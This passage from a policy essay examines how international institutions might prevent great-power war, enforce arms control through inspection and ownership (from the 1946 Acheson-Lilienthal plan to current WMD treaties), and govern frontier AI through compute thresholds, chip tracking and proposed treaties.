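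These powers can be combined in at least two ways. In one, the great powers disarm and a world force becomes stronger than any of them. In the other, they keep some of their weapons and the institution adds enough strength to the weaker side of a dispute to deter an attack. The second requires much less world government and seems more attainable, but the great powers would still have weapons that could cause a catastrophe. Perhaps only the first would be enough to prevent civilizational devastation, Bostrom's lower threshold, over centuries.

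In both cases the mandate is very hard to limit by subject, because nobody can list everything that great powers may fight about. A treaty on nuclear weapons, by contrast, can list the materials it covers. Fearon's examples of disputes include a Spanish king, islands near Leningrad, Russian policy towards the Balkans, and the price of oil after Iraq invaded Kuwait. Economic growth alone can start a preventive war, although it violates no one's rights. An institution with the power to settle every dispute that might lead to great-power war could end up ruling on trade, borders, minorities or technology.

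Letting the institution act only when a great-power war is a real danger gives a state that wants it to take up a grievance a reason to threaten war, and the institution cannot easily tell a bluff from a real threat. If it acts only on threats it believes, states will try to make their threats more convincing, for example by mobilizing troops. If it acts earlier to avoid this, it has to judge which ordinary disagreements might become dangerous in ten or twenty years, and almost any of them might.

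## Suppressing arms races in weapons of mass destruction

Suppressing arms races in weapons of mass destruction, the second item on Bostrom's list, looks better suited to a narrow mandate than preventing war does, because a treaty can name the weapons and materials it covers. The hard part is finding out whether states comply and acting quickly enough if one does not.

### When restraint is stable

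Game theorists often model an arms race as a prisoners' dilemma, in which each state does better by arming whatever its rival does, even though both would be better off if neither armed. Suppose two rival states each value a world where neither has a certain weapon at 10. If both build it, each gets 4, because they have paid for the weapon and now live with more danger. If only one builds it, that state can dictate terms and gets 14, while the other gets nothing. Each state therefore does better by building the weapon, whether its rival holds back (14 rather than 10) or builds it too (4 rather than 0). So both build it and get 4, when both could have had 10.

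Inspection can change this. Suppose that when inspectors catch a cheater, its rival also arms and the cheater gets 4. That is 10 less than it would get by cheating successfully, while successful cheating gains only 4 over keeping the agreement. A state then does better on average by keeping the agreement if the chance of detection is above 40 per cent, because 10 times that chance is more than 4. In general, to deter cheating, the chance of detection times the loss from being caught must exceed the gain from cheating successfully.

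An institution can therefore inspect less if it punishes more. If sanctions reduced a caught cheater's result to minus 6, the loss from being caught would be 20, and a chance of detection above 20 per cent would be enough to deter cheating. But if the prize is large, inspection has to be nearly perfect. If being the only state with nuclear weapons were worth 110 instead of 14, and a caught cheater still got 4, the chance of detection would have to be more than 94 per cent.

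Each state also has to believe that its rival is keeping the agreement. With a 60 per cent chance of detection, cheating on an honest rival is worth 8 on average, which is less than a state gets by complying. But a state whose rival is secretly arming gets 4 if it arms too, and nothing if it does not. If it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival is cheating, it does better by cheating as well. Inspectors therefore have to be able to show that a state is complying, as well as detect cheating.

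Detecting a violation and responding to it must also take less time in total than the state needs for breakout. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, publishes figures that can be used to check this. Its "significant quantity" is roughly the amount of material from which a state might make one bomb. The "conversion time" is how long the state would need to turn the material into metal bomb components, and the "timeliness goal" is how soon inspectors aim to detect that the material has gone missing.

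| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials as pure, unused compounds | As above | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

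In every row, the inspectors' detection goal is at least as long as the longest conversion time. Even if inspectors met their goal, a state that had secretly prepared everything else could make the components before they noticed the loss. It would still have to assemble the bomb and find a way to deliver it, which the conversion times leave out. But other states need time to respond. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, nobody had to detect the violation, and the Security Council imposed sanctions within four days. The coalition that drove Iraq out still took more than five months to begin its attack. At that speed, force would come in time only if the state was using low-enriched uranium, needed most of a year to convert it, and was caught well before the inspectors' goal.

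An institution is unlikely ever to be fast enough to stop a state that already holds plutonium or highly enriched uranium from building a weapon, so it would do better to keep states from holding these materials.

### Owning what is dangerous

Advisers to the US State Department reached a similar conclusion in 1946, eleven years before the IAEA existed. A committee under Dean Acheson had asked five consultants how the world might control atomic energy. David Lilienthal of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public electricity agency, chaired the group. The other members were J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, and three executives from the telephone, chemical and electrical industries. Their seven weeks of work produced *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which proposed what historians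 call the Acheson-Lilienthal plan. The plan was the first serious attempt to work out an institution's powers from the physics of a danger.

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report first considered inspection and reached the unanimous conclusion that a ban on atomic weapons could not rely on it. Much of the work needed to produce atomic power is also needed to make atomic bombs, so inspectors at a plant would have to judge what its operators intended. Inspectors would also have to know as much as the operators, because nobody can search effectively for a factory that works on a principle they have never heard of.

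The human obstacles seemed even worse. By one estimate, a single uranium enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors. They would have to question people of every rank and track where scientists, and probably students, worked. Barnard and colleagues doubted that able people would take such a dreary job, and expected Americans to resent foreign inspectors as much as anyone else would. Every accusation would also increase the suspicion that gives states a reason to cheat.

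The proposed Atomic Development Authority would own and run all dangerous atomic activities. An activity counted as dangerous if it helped to solve one of the three main problems in making a bomb: obtaining the raw materials, turning them into enough plutonium or enriched uranium, and building the weapon. Only the Authority could mine and refine uranium, enrich it, produce plutonium or study atomic explosives. States and companies could use radioactive tracers in medicine, run small research reactors and, under licence, generate power in reactors that used up their fuel without making more.

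If only the Authority may mine uranium, any mine run by a state is a violation, and inspectors don't have to prove that the uranium is meant for weapons, as they would if states could mine it for peaceful purposes. Inspectors can also detect a violation much earlier, while the state still has to process the ore, produce the bomb material and build the weapon. The consultants thought that even a state that seized the fuel from a licensed power reactor might need two or three years to make a few bombs.

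They expected the Authority to need large-scale inspection only for raw materials. If it suspected a site that it had no right to enter, it might have to convince the International Court that it had good grounds. An institution with a strong power over one industry could therefore manage with a weaker power to search everywhere else. Under the test of necessity, taking away the institution's ownership of mines would not make it less intrusive, because it would then need many more inspectors.

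The plan depended on uranium being the only natural substance that can sustain a chain reaction, and that assumption held up well. The consultants did not expect anyone to reproduce the sun's fusion reactions on earth in the foreseeable future, but the United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952. Control of uranium would still have covered hydrogen bombs, because they need a fission bomb to set them off.

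A weaker part of the plan was denaturing, which meant mixing another isotope into reactor fuel to make it useless for bombs. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), which studies the episode for lessons about AI and other technologies, calls this hope misguided. Other scientists and General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, criticized the idea as soon as the plan became public. It was partly sound for uranium, since ordinary reactor fuel today cannot explode unless it is enriched further. But there is no practical way to make plutonium useless for bombs, and the plan would have let states run reactors on it.

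The consultants admitted that the line between dangerous and safe would move, and wanted the Authority to keep re-examining it. They left open which changes would need the consent of governments. So even a mandate based on a single chemical element needed somebody with the power to revise it.

The Authority would have had almost no force of its own. A United Nations guard at its plants could be "little more than a token". Instead, under its charter, plants and stockpiles would be spread among countries, so that if one state seized those on its territory, others would have similar ones on theirs. This would protect the large states from each other, but a small state with no plant would have to depend on friendly states.

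### Baruch's changes and the Soviet refusal

President Truman gave the plan to Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. On 14 June 1946, Baruch told its members that they had to make "a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005). By then he had changed the plan considerably.

According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the original plan relied on openness and cooperation rather than immediate punishment. Baruch wanted swift and certain punishment, possibly including atomic attack, and no Security Council veto in atomic matters. He also wanted a survey of Soviet resources as the first step. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, he shifted responsibility for mining and refining to private industry, which removed the plan's earliest and clearest warning of a violation. In terms of the first condition, Baruch's changes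 increased a violator's loss if caught but made violations harder to detect.

Several American critics thought the argument over the veto was a distraction. Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, pointed out that the other states would be free to do whatever they thought necessary if one broke the treaty, including going to war. This seems right when the violator is a great power, since the risk of war would hold the others back under any voting rule. The veto matters more when a permanent member protects a smaller state, because that member can block sanctions the others would otherwise impose at little risk.

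The Soviet Union answered five days later with a proposal that reversed the order. States would destroy all atomic weapons within three months, each would punish its own violators under domestic law, and the veto would stay. Each government wanted the other to make the first sacrifice. Wallace complained that Baruch's plan asked the Soviet Union to show its only two cards, its uranium resources and the state of its research, before the Americans decided whether to go on playing. In December, ten members of the Commission voted for the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained.

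Soviet leaders had several reasons to refuse. Inspectors would learn where Soviet mines and plants were, which would help anyone planning to bomb them. The United States could keep making bombs for most of the transition. The United Nations was full of American allies, and a Soviet physicist who advised the delegation thought any controlling body would probably be American in reality. Stalin also wanted his own bomb. Andrei Gromyko, who had presented the Soviet proposal, said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the bomb.

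American support was weak too. Many officials thought the United States needed the bomb to defend Europe and expected to keep their monopoly for years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The two countries' combined arsenals grew from fewer than 20 weapons in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

Craig concludes from this in *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma* that neither side would have accepted anything less than a world government with real authority. He cites the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, who thought even a 99 per cent guarantee against cheating was too weak. This fits the first condition, since the required chance of detection approaches certainty as the gain from cheating grows. But this is a single case, and Zaidi and Dafoe think there were so many obstacles that better policymaking would probably not have saved the negotiations. They suggest that two equally strong powers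 with fewer quarrels in Europe and Asia might have come closer. The failure of 1946 therefore shows how hard it was for a state with the bomb and a rival without one to agree, but not what two equally armed states would require.

### Inspection as a threat

Soviet fears about inspectors were an early example of a more general problem. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue that inspectors who see enough to be sure that a state is complying may also see enough to help its enemies attack it. They argue that this is why rivals rarely agree to build fewer weapons, even though both sides could save resources by doing so.

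In the earlier example, an agreement is worth 10 to each state and an arms race is worth 4, so a state will accept inspection as long as the expected loss from the danger it creates is less than 6. Suppose letting inspectors in everywhere gives the rival a 10 per cent chance of a successful surprise attack, which would mean a loss of 100 for the state. The expected loss is then 10, so the state refuses even if it has no intention of cheating. A deal is possible only if some level of inspection is thorough enough to reassure the rival and still leaves the state reasonably safe.

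Coe and Vaynman present evidence from three cases: Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the superpowers in the Cold War. They estimate that these arms races made up almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over the past two centuries.

Iraq is the most striking case, because it had destroyed most of its forbidden weapons in 1991 and still obstructed the UN inspectors who came to check. Its leaders had reason to worry about the inspections. American intelligence used them to listen in on the communications of Saddam Hussein's security services, and in December 1998 American and British aircraft struck security and military sites, among others, in Iraq. But Saddam also had other motives, such as hiding his weakness from Iran, so the case supports the theory without showing that the fear of attack was decisive.

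The same quarrel stopped the most ambitious disarmament talks of the Cold War. In 1961, the American negotiator John McCloy and his Soviet counterpart Valerian Zorin agreed on a set of principles for general and complete disarmament. Ranney recounts that these included reliable ways to settle disputes peacefully and an international police force with a monopoly of internationally usable military force. The General Assembly endorsed the principles that December, but no treaty followed. McCloy wanted inspectors to verify the weapons that each side still had at each stage, as well as those it destroyed. Zorin refused because he regarded inspecting the remaining weapons as espionage. Without those inspections, the Americans could confirm how many missiles the Soviet Union had destroyed, but not how many it had left.

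Arms control became easier when states could count weapons without exposing them to attack. In the 1960s, satellites began to photograph missile silos and submarine bases. By the middle of that decade, Bostrom notes, both superpowers also had forces that were reasonably sure to survive a first strike, largely because nobody could find submarines at sea, even knowing how many a rival had. The first treaty limiting long-range missiles followed in 1972.

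This suggests that abolishing nuclear weapons would make inspection harder to accept, because states accept it most easily when they have weapons that would survive an attack. A state that gives up these weapons becomes more vulnerable to what inspectors reveal, while its rivals need the inspections to be more thorough. An international inspectorate can help if it reports only violations, but states have to trust that its staff are not working for their home governments, as some inspectors in Iraq were.

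### What the present treaties can compel

Three treaties now deal with weapons of mass destruction across most of the world. They differ greatly in what they ask of their members.

| | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Chemical Weapons Convention | Biological Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must do without the weapons | All members except five | All members | All members |
| Routine inspection | Declared nuclear material in the other members | Declared stocks and weapons plants, and parts of the chemical industry | None |
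| Access to suspected sites | Special inspections, which North Korea refused in 1993; wider access in states that accept an additional protocol | Challenge inspections, which members may not refuse | None, though a member can complain to the Security Council |
| Notice needed to leave | Three months | 90 days | Three months |

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, allows only the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China to have nuclear weapons. These five promise to negotiate in good faith on disarmament, but the treaty sets no deadline. The IAEA can inspect the other members and report violations to the Security Council, but it cannot force a state to admit inspectors. North Korea turned inspectors away from two suspected sites in 1993, announced that it was leaving the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Since a state may leave with three months' notice, it can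 prepare to build nuclear weapons while it is a member in good standing and then withdraw. The treaty has nevertheless helped to keep the number of nuclear-armed states down to nine.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has the strongest inspection powers on paper. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member, and only a three-quarters vote of the treaty organization's Executive Council can stop it. No member has ever asked for one. Routine inspections have achieved more, and by July 2023 members had destroyed all their declared stocks, over 70,000 tonnes. Syria joined in 2013, but the organization's investigators later found that its air force had used sarin in 2017. In 2021 the other members suspended Syria's voting rights. Losing a vote is a small penalty, so the convention probably works mainly because most armies see little to gain from chemical weapons.

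The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Russia admitted to the programme in 1992. Members spent the following years negotiating a protocol on inspection, which the United States rejected in 2001. It argued that inspectors would probably miss cheating and might expose its defence research and its companies' trade secrets.

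Both criticisms have some force, because biological weapons do not depend on a scarce material like uranium. A state can quickly grow a large stock of bacteria from a small sample, using equipment that vaccine makers also use. Inspectors therefore have no significant quantity to check for, and an authority has no rare ore to own. Since the Acheson-Lilienthal approach does not work for biological weapons, a ban has to rely more on reducing what a state could gain from them, for example through vaccines and good public health.

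The nuclear arrangements have recently weakened further. New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and up to 18 inspections of the other a year. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023, so treaty verification had ended well before the limits expired. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conferences of 2015 and 2022 ended without an agreed final document, and members scheduled the next one for New York in April and May 2026. These conferences work by consensus and could not order the five nuclear powers to disarm even if every other member wanted them to.

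Both conditions failed at once in Iran. In June 2025, the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which contains more than ten significant quantities of uranium-235. Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites that month, and Iran suspended its cooperation with the agency. By November, inspectors had been unable to verify the stock for five months, though they aim to check such material every month. The bombing mainly targeted sites that inspectors had visited for years, and Iranian officials accused the agency of helping the attackers. Israel and the United States had plenty of their own intelligence, so the inspections may have added little. But other states may conclude that letting inspectors in will not protect them from attack, which would worsen the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe.

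### Disarming everyone, or arming the institution

A stronger institution would have to choose between Bostrom's two remedies, disarming every state under inspection or keeping its own arsenal. The 1946 plan avoided this choice. Zaidi and Dafoe note that it did not say what would happen to the existing bombs, probably on purpose, because some supporters wanted to destroy them and others wanted the United Nations to use them for policing.

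Complete disarmament makes both conditions as hard as possible to meet. Five hidden warheads change little when several states have hundreds, but they may let their owner dictate terms to everyone else when no other state has any. A state therefore gains more by cheating, and breakout takes less time because it needs fewer bombs.

Giving the institution its own arsenal would reverse this. If it had a hundred warheads on submarines, a state with five bombs could destroy cities but could not win a war. Inspectors could then miss a small programme without disaster, as long as they caught a large one, so the institution could leave most of society alone. In the earlier example, this would be like cutting the value of successful cheating from 110 back towards 14, lowering the required chance of detection from 94 per cent towards 40.

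But someone would have to command the submarines, and every state would have to trust whoever did. Craig argues that a world government without a monopoly of war-making weapons could not control a nuclear-armed great power, and that the two would eventually come into conflict. The political theorist Daniel Deudney, whom he criticizes, fears that a world state with such a monopoly could kill its own citizens with impunity. Deudney would prefer many arms-control institutions that limit states and one another. Craig replies that Russia or China would see these institutions as disguised American rule. Both objections are reasonable, but they leave little room for agreement, because Deudney would consider an institution strong enough to satisfy Craig too dangerous.

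A state may also doubt that the institution would destroy a city of ten million people because their government had built five bombs. Conventional forces would make a more believable threat, but relying on them would bring back the problems of an international armed force.

In *The Abolition* (1984), the writer Jonathan Schell proposed "weaponless deterrence", which would avoid both a world state and an international arsenal. In an earlier book he had argued that ending the nuclear danger would require replacing the system of sovereign states. He now thought deterrence had already achieved part of this by freezing the borders that great powers might otherwise fight over. States could therefore sign a treaty that accepted the stalemate and abolished the weapons. Each would keep the knowledge and plants it needed to rebuild them within weeks, along with defences against a small attack. If one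 state cheated, the others would rearm, and because every state would know this, none would have reason to cheat.

Thomas Schelling had examined the same idea in *The Role of Deterrence in Total Disarmament* (1962). He argued that disarmament cannot remove the ability to make weapons, so its stability depends on what happens if states race to rearm. Suppose two states, A and B, can each produce a first bomb 60 days after starting and another every two days after that. A starts in secret, and B notices after 20 days and follows. By the time B has its first bomb, A has about ten. That is enough to destroy all of B's plants and win if B has five, but not if B has 30, in which case A's head start is worth much less. Schelling therefore thought that states might be safer if they kept some ability to rearm and spread it out. The consultants of 1946 wanted to distribute the Authority's plants for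 the same reason.

He was more pessimistic in *A World Without Nuclear Weapons?* (2009). He expected a dozen or so countries to keep plans to rebuild their weapons at short notice and to attack one another's plants. Every crisis would be a nuclear crisis, because the first state to get a few bombs could threaten or attack the rest. Schell can answer that this is still better than a world with thousands of warheads ready to launch, since governments would have weeks rather than minutes to stop a war. But in those weeks they would also have to decide whether to strike the other side's plants before they produced bombs.

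Schell's weaponless deterrence also conflicts with disarmament under strict inspection. It needs many plants and fast rearmament so that no state can win by starting early, whereas an institution that relies on inspectors needs few plants and slow rearmament so that it has time to act. A state that follows one set of rules looks like a violator under the other, so an institution cannot combine the two.

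Of these arrangements, Schell's gives a global institution the least power. The institution would need inspectors and agreed rules about plants, but neither a monopoly of force nor ownership of an industry. Whether that is enough depends on the threshold. A war that began with ten or twenty bombs on each side would be horrific, but much less likely to cause human extinction than a war fought with today's arsenals. It could still cross Bostrom's lower threshold if it hit the largest cities, ruined harvests or lasted long enough for both sides to rebuild the arsenals they had abolished.

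## Controlling dangerous technologies before they are used

Bostrom's list also includes regulating races to develop potentially ruinous technologies and regulating how people deploy them. Arms control is a poor guide to this task. A nuclear warhead has one purpose and belongs to a government, and its destructive power has been known since 1945. Most of these technologies have civilian uses. The same AI model may be able to write software for a hospital and break into the hospital's network, and the same machine can make DNA for a vaccine or for a virus. Private companies develop these technologies, individuals may be able to copy them, and their dangers may become clear only after someone has used them.

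Regulators who want to control a technology before it is used have to act on poor evidence. *Architecture Without an Architect*, Chesterman's (2026) review of a book by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, recalls a dilemma David Collingridge described in 1980: a technology is easy to control early, when its risks are uncertain, but control becomes more expensive as the risks become clearer.

A race makes waiting harder still. Suppose two companies have almost finished the same powerful system. Being first is worth 100 to a company and being second is worth nothing. Releasing the system at once carries a 5 per cent chance of a catastrophe that leaves everyone with nothing, and a year of testing would cut this to 1 per cent. If both companies make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first, so each can expect 49.5 if they test and 47.5 if they rush. But a company that rushes while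 the other tests can expect 95 and leaves its rival with nothing, so both rush. A rule that made both test would be better for both companies, and far better for everyone else, whose losses neither company counts. The rule would fail if a third company that it didn't bind could rush.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models a race between teams that can gain speed by neglecting safety, and finds that the danger grows as the teams learn more about one another's capabilities. Inspectors who tell each side how strong the other is may help to prevent a war, but in a technological race they could increase the danger unless the institution can also make the leading teams wait.

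### Binding companies or binding states

An institution can regulate private developers itself or oblige governments to do it. The European Union regulates them itself. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from a company that provides general-purpose AI models, test the models, and fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. This works because the companies want to sell in Europe and the Commission can rely on the courts and police of 27 member states. A global institution would have to build similar leverage and means of enforcement, or rely on its members for them.

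The Security Council chose to work through governments in resolution 1540, which it adopted unanimously in April 2004. Two months earlier, the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan had confessed on television to selling nuclear technology abroad. His network had ordered centrifuge parts from a factory in Malaysia, which had no comprehensive law controlling their export. The weapons treaties bound states but left gaps that a private network could use.

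UN Security Council Resolution 1540 forbids states to help non-state actors obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It also requires every state to pass and enforce laws that bar these actors from making, acquiring, moving or using such weapons. States must track and guard related materials and control their borders and exports. The mandate is narrow, but it has the strong authority of any binding Council decision. India, among others, objected that the Council was making law for the whole world. A committee collects reports from governments and connects states that need help with those that offer it, but its instruments are weak because it cannot inspect anything or punish anyone.

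By 2022, 185 of the 193 member states had sent the committee at least one report. But each report is a government's own account of its laws, and the committee has no inspectors to check whether anyone enforces them. Its reviews have found particular gaps in how states secure biological materials. Malaysia did not pass a comprehensive law on strategic exports until 2010. A small state with few laboratories and overworked officials has little reason to legislate quickly.

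Penalties would probably speed this up. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, lists states that fall short, and banks become warier of doing business there. In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), Julia Morse found that listed states were quicker to criminalize terrorist financing. States that ignore resolution 1540 face no comparable penalty.

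### When one state endangers all

The world can tolerate some poor compliance with resolution 1540, because a group that wants a nuclear bomb still has to find scarce material and skilled people. In Bostrom's "easy nukes" case, it could tolerate almost none. If each of 193 states independently had a 99 per cent chance of stopping every catastrophic act on its territory over some period, the chance that all of them succeeded would be 14 per cent. If each had a 99.9 per cent chance, it would be 82 per cent.

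A global institution would therefore need to improve policing in the worst-policed state. If the state was willing but poor, money and training might be enough. If it refused, the institution would have to coerce it or police its territory without its consent. If the state was also a great power, the institution would need the kind of force that Clark and Sohn wanted for preventing war.

The objection from liberty applies even if the policing is honest and competent. Suppose software identified 99 per cent of the 8,000 or so people who, on Bostrom's guess, would want to cause mass destruction, and wrongly flagged one innocent person in a thousand each year. The police would have to question or watch eight million innocent people as well as 7,920 dangerous ones, so about 999 of every 1,000 suspects would be innocent.

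Bostrom's imagined system has safeguards, such as blurring intimate images and supervising the officers who review the recordings. These would protect people from a prying official but not from a government that changed its definition of suspicious behaviour. Dissidents can sometimes escape a bad government by going abroad, but a system that works only if it covers every country would take that option away.

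Bostrom recognizes that building such a system is risky even if nobody intends to switch it on. Whether to build it in advance depends largely on how much warning a black ball would give. Governments could wait if they would have several years between discovering an easy way to kill millions and seeing it spread. His argument is strongest if instructions could spread online within a week, because waiting would then be impossible. But nobody currently knows of such a technology, and the danger from a government with total surveillance is much easier to foresee.

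If a dangerous technology must pass through a few people or organisations before it reaches everyone, the institution can take the milder course of regulating only them. If there are five of them, and each is 99 per cent reliable, the chance that none fails is about 95 per cent.

### Why AI proposals start with chips

Advanced AI may be such a technology, at least for now. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, requires data, algorithms, skilled people and computing hardware. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, and people take their knowledge with them when they change jobs. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) explains why hardware is easier to control.

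Training a frontier AI model takes many thousands of specialized chips, according to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025). A building full of these chips needs so much electricity and cooling that it is hard to hide. A chip can be in only one place and do one job at a time, so a state can deny others the use of a chip by withholding it. Few companies can make these chips. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns.

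Inspectors can also estimate the size of a training run. If a company uses 10,000 chips for 90 days, and each chip does 500 trillion useful operations a second, the total is about 4 × 10^25 operations. That is roughly twice the research group Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. A rule could therefore apply only to training runs above a certain number of operations, and would not affect most people who use or study AI.

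Such a rule has to take effect before a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone can copy published weights and run them on far less hardware than training required. If a published model turned out to be a black ball, governments would have to police everyone with a suitable computer, which would recreate the "easy nukes" problem.

Better algorithms gradually weaken any fixed computing threshold. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a system that takes 6.4 × 10^25 operations today would take 10^24 in four years, so the institution would have to cut its threshold to a sixty-fourth to keep the same systems out of reach.

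The estimate is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues give a range of 5 to 14 months for each halving, so the factor over four years could be anything from about 11 to almost 800. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Gundlach and colleagues, found that much of the gain appears only in large models, and that progress in small ones has been far slower than people assumed. If so, a low threshold would last longer than the simple calculation suggests.

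An institution can respond by lowering the computing threshold, but then it has to regulate a growing number of people who each have less hardware. It can also restrict research into better algorithms, which would extend its mandate beyond hardware. Or it can treat the threshold as temporary and look for another method while it still works. Chesterman reports that Maas would regulate what AI systems can do rather than the techniques behind them. This targets the danger more directly than a limit on computing does, but a limit on computing can apply before a system is built. A developer usually has to build a system before anyone can test what it can do, and by then it may already be dangerous.

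### Four proposals for AI

In May 2023, three of OpenAI's founders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, published a post called *Governance of Superintelligence*. They expected the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for AI projects above a threshold of capability or computing power. The agency would inspect systems, require audits, test whether systems met safety standards and limit their deployment. It would focus on existential risk and leave other matters, such as what an AI may say, to individual countries.

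That proposal is very close to a narrow mandate in Bostrom's sense, and it came from a company the agency would have regulated. But the post did not say how the agency would make decisions or what would happen to a state that refused its inspectors. The IAEA, which the post used as its model, could not make North Korea open two suspected sites.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international organization that would certify states' jurisdictions rather than license companies. The organization would set minimum standards and check whether each state's regulation met them. Members would refuse imports produced with AI from uncertified states and would not sell those states AI chips. These trade restrictions would give the organization leverage that resolution 1540 lacks. States would still license their own companies, could set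 stricter rules, and would keep control of military AI.

But the trade penalty may be much broader than the mandate. As more industries use AI, a ban on goods made with it comes close to a ban on all trade. Threatening such a ban might persuade a small state to comply, but the threat would be hard to believe if the uncertified state were the United States or China. Excluding military AI makes agreement easier but leaves some of the most dangerous uses outside the agreement.

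In *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, Dennis, Clare, Hawkins and colleagues (2024) judged nine policy areas by four reasons for states to act together: harm that crosses borders, companies moving to places with lax rules, differences in states' ability to regulate, and the need for compatible systems. They found that acting together had strong benefits for oversight of computing providers, model evaluations, incident monitoring, risk management and content provenance (tracing where a picture or text came from). The benefits were lower or mixed for data privacy, the origin of training data, bias and the distribution of chips, so the case for leaving these to states is stronger.

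These are sensible reasons for cooperation, but they do not identify a minimal set of powers. A common way to label AI-generated pictures would be useful in every country, but its absence would hardly make catastrophe likely. Control over where chips go has only a mixed score, but a ban on dangerous training may be impossible to verify without it. Chesterman's own list is shorter. He thinks the main gap is the absence of red lines against AI that people cannot control or contain. He adds rules that let investigators trace an AI system's actions to a person, company or state. Existing human rights and product liability laws could deal with bias and ordinary safety.

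The strictest proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit. Barnett and Scher, two of its researchers, had earlier argued for an "Off Switch", the legal and technical means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere if governments decided to. In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and colleagues turned this into a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training that uses more than 10^24 operations, about a twentieth of the estimated amount used to train GPT-4. It would also ban further training of an existing model if that training uses more than 10^23 operations, and monitor new training that uses between 10^22 and 10^24.

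To enforce these limits, members would track the production and sale of AI chips. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to keep it in a declared facility, where inspectors could check how it was used. At 500 trillion useful operations a second each, 16 chips would take about four years to reach 10^24 operations. But if algorithms became 64 times more efficient, the same chips could do equivalent work in just over three weeks, so the draft also restricts research that would advance superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify.

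States would keep their existing AI applications and could regulate them as they liked. The treaty covers a narrow subject, but its methods are intrusive. It would shut down most of the leading AI companies' current business and forbid some researchers to work on certain mathematical and engineering problems. If superintelligence is as dangerous as MIRI believes, that is a small sacrifice. People who think the risk is much lower will reasonably object to giving inspectors so much power over research. The draft acknowledges that the political will for it does not yet exist, and Barnett and Scher acknowledge that a halt is not a complete strategy and might have to last for decades.

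| Proposal | Mandate | Authority | Instruments | Left to states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Existential risk from the most capable systems | An international authority, with no stated voting rule | Inspection, audits, tests, limits on deployment | What AI may say; weaker systems |
| Trager and colleagues, 2023 | Minimum standards for civilian AI | Certification of states; those outside lose trade | Review of national regulation, import bans, chip export controls | Licensing companies, stricter rules, military AI |
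| Dennis and colleagues, 2024 | Areas where cooperation brings clear benefits, not all of them catastrophic | Not a plan for a single institution | Vary by area | A weaker case for joint action on privacy, bias and chip distribution |
| MIRI draft, 2025 | Preventing superintelligence until it is safe | Binding limits on members, and pressure on others | Chip tracking, inspection, limits on training and research | Existing applications and small-scale training |

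Barnett and Scher also consider arrangements without a global institution. In one, the United States races ahead and takes control of AI development worldwide, a version of Bostrom's dominant superpower. In another, countries keep AI progress slow by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. They rate the risk of war as high in both. These ratings are their own judgements, but their reasoning about sabotage is persuasive. The threat deters only while states can see and reach each other's projects, and they would lose that ability if projects became smaller or better hidden.

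### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

None of these institutions exists. Chesterman recalls that when governments discussed AI at a UN summit in 2024, they did not want an ambitious new institution and lacked the money for one. He also stresses that a few companies decide what to build, how fast and with what safeguards, although states still have power over markets, infrastructure and the companies themselves.

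In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of one of those companies, Anthropic, asked for more control in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for independent evaluators working inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators, which it could do alone. A company cannot deliver global cooperation, which depends above all on the United States and China.

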